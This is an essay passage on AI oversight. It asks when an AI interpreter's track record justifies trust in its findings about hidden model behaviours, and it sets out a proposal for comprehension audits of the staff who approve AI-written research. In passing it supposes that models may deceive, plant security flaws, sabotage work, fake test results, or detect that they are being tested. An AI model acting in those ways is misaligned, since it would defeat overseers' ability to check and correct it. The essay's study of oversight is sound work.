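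A test can succeed for the wrong reason, as the description that recommended random characters shows. Omissions are a worse problem. If an interpreter makes 50 true claims about a model but leaves out the one hidden behaviour that matters, every test of those claims will succeed. People could demand a claim that covers omissions, such as "no prompt makes this model insert a security flaw". A single counterexample would refute that claim, but people could never confirm it by trying prompts, because there are far too many. A formal proof could confirm it, but only if someone could define "security flaw" precisely.

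People could decide whether to rely on the interpreter from its record, by giving it cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. They would need to understand the cases, the correct answers and the scoring, but not how the interpreter works or why it reaches its verdicts. Reliabilists defend this approach.

If an interpreter identified the hidden behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, an overseer could be 95% confident that the interpreter would fail on fewer than about 5% of similar models. But the 56 models have only 14 different behaviours between them. If success on one model with a given behaviour practically guaranteed success on the others with that behaviour, there would be only 14 independent cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 19%.

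Even a much larger collection would consist mainly of planted faults, which may not resemble accidental ones. The interpreter may also detect that it is being tested, and its track record may no longer apply once developers retrain either the interpreter or the model it examines.

The less people understand about how an interpreter works, the more they have to assume that new cases will resemble old ones. A developer can choose an interpreter for its track record and then test the claims behind each important verdict. If several of those claims turn out to be false, the developer has a reason to stop relying on the track record.

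A track record gives no reasons for a verdict, so the claim that people must be able to check those reasons is too strong wherever a track record is enough. It is arguably enough for the misuse probes that Google and Anthropic use. People have a much better reason to insist on an explanation they can test when the concern is deception by the model itself, because reliable examples of it are lacking.

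### Audits of what people understand

AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems, so people may also lose track of how an interpreter was built and tested. Bodkin and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that human understanding should limit how far developers automate this work.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of code to overwhelm reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Reviewers who don't understand the work may miss honest mistakes, faked test results or sabotage, and some of these flaws could end up in the next model. The three researchers conclude that approval means little unless the person who gives it understands the work. Like other proposals, theirs would pause development when a model shows dangerous abilities or signs of misalignment,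 but it would also do so when the people responsible can't explain what they have built.

The researchers analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations for evidence that human attention is declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code, although some of that other code may have involved AI that the researchers couldn't detect. This suggests that reviewers are stretched, but comments are only a rough measure of understanding, and private laboratories may work differently.

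In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it in advance. They then question the staff responsible at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect. The auditors check that the staff understood the work when they approved it, and didn't just memorise facts for the meeting.

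The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team has to stop developing the work, and the company has to hold back any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Staff can appeal, and the company must not punish individuals for gaps in their knowledge.

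Auditors could check only a sample. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The method is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single project that nobody understands. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing projects with warning signs, such as very little human review.

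Bodkin and colleagues require staff to have a deep understanding only of a project's design, code and process. Staff must also be familiar with its results, but they don't have to explain the model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour. This answers the possible objection that the standard is impossible to meet because nobody fully understands how large models work. It makes the audits feasible but limits what they can guarantee, because a team could pass with full marks and still release a model with a fault that nobody had noticed.

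The audits therefore do not require features or circuits that people can read. If the project were an AI interpreter, its developers would have to explain how they trained it, which cases they tested it on and how they dealt with unexpected results, but they would not have to know what its activations meant. People need those explanations to judge an interpreter's record, so the proposal fits a limited form of the human-check claim much better than the claim that overseers need human concepts.

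Bodkin and colleagues discuss several other objections. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail it, so the strongest version of the audits would be mandatory and would not let companies choose their auditors. Competing companies may weaken the rules. Staff may cram for the meeting, or take the blame for systems they had little power to control. Short notice and the ban on punishment are meant to reduce these last two risks, but nobody has tried the audits.

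The researchers propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. The pilot could show whether auditors agree and whether the workload is manageable. But if the auditors found few gaps in the staff's understanding, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance.

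The most basic objection is that humans may not need to understand the research if AI systems can review one another's work reliably. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that such review is adequate, and that human oversight should remain until somebody makes a strong safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. AI review could therefore replace human understanding of the research one day, but someone would first have to decide whether the safety case was convincing. If AI systems made that decision too, their judgment would also need to be checked.
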